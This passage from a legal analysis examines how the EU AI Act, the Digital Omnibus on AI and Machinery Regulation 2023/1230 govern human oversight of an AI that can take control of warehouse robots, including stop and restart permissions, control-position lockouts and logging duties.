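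The word "effectively" may offer some protection against a veto that exists only on paper. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which addresses part of the mismatch Woods and colleagues described. But it does not specify how many seconds a person must have to act, or how many machines one person may supervise, for oversight to count as effective. Technical standards could supply these details, but the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one standard for high-risk AI had appeared, and it concerns quality management.

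These duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of high-risk uses, which includes AI safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas and electricity. They will apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the group of products to which the Act's main duties apply directly, so Article 14 will not apply directly to an AI that serves as a safety component in a warehouse robot. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect Article 14, but their wording on takeovers could be stricter or looser than Article 14's.

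Under the Omnibus, an AI counts as a safety component if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The introductory text excludes AI that is solely for convenience or efficiency. An AI that takes over robots to prevent collisions would seem to qualify, while one that only plans faster routes might not.

### What the machinery rules require

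The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces an older directive on machinery. It covers warehouse robots but generally not cars or aircraft, so it offers little guidance on robotaxis or drones. Annex III has specific rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which can travel and work safely without an operator's constant involvement.

The regulation defines a supervisor as "a person responsible for the supervision of autonomous mobile machinery", so an AI cannot fill this legal role, however much of the fleet it directs. Where relevant, the machine must have a supervisory function that lets this person receive information and alerts and give limited orders remotely. The machine must not be able to operate when this function is inactive.

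The orders are very limited. The function may "only allow actions to stop and to start remotely" or to move the machine to a safe position and state. It must allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. The machine's own controls have more freedom, as this reading of the rules for robot 47 shows:

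| Action | Person using the supervisory function | Automatic control system |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the robot | Yes, if they can see it | Yes |
| Restart it | Yes, if they can see it | Yes, if this creates no hazard |
| Move it to a safe position | Yes, if they can see it | Yes, within its defined task and area |
| Drive it through the rest of a delivery | No | Yes, within its defined task and area |
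| Take over from someone at another control position | Only to stop it | Only to stop it |

The regulation expressly allows a machine in automatic mode to restart or change its operating conditions without human intervention if this creates no hazard, so it does not forbid an automatic system from starting a takeover. It also treats machines that work together under common control as a single piece of machinery, so the warehouse AI could plausibly count as part of the fleet's control system. But the regulation does not mention supervisory AI by name, and authorities have not yet applied it to one.

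Such an AI could not do everything described in the opening example. The robot's control system must perform its safety functions by itself, even while it follows remote orders. The AI could bypass the software that chooses robot 47's path, but the robot would still have to brake when it detected a person. Once a technician is using one control position, the others must be locked out of everything except stopping the robot, much as industrial standards for robot arms require.

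The limits on remote orders also affect the shift operator. An operator who steers a robot by remote control is a "driver" under the regulation, not a supervisor, and different rules apply, including a requirement that the robot stop automatically if the driver loses control or if a signal confirming the connection does not arrive in time.

One detail seems badly drafted. Read literally, it bars the supervisor even from stopping a robot remotely when the camera has failed, which is when a stop might be most useful. The robot's protective devices and emergency stop would still work, but somebody might have to walk over to press the button.

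Other provisions fit rule-level responsibility well. Manufacturers must set the limits of safety functions in their risk assessment, and neither operators nor a learning machine may change settings in ways that could create a hazard. People must be able to correct a learning machine at all times to keep it safe. Designers must also avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", so a design that relied on one person watching 100 robots all shift would be hard to justify.

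The regulation also requires a log of interventions and safety software versions covering the five years after each software upload, and machines that learn must keep data on the decisions of their safety software for one year. But these records serve only to show regulators that the machine complies. An operator accused of ignoring a ten-second warning would need the same data to show that five other robots had failed at that moment, but would have to find another legal route to get it.
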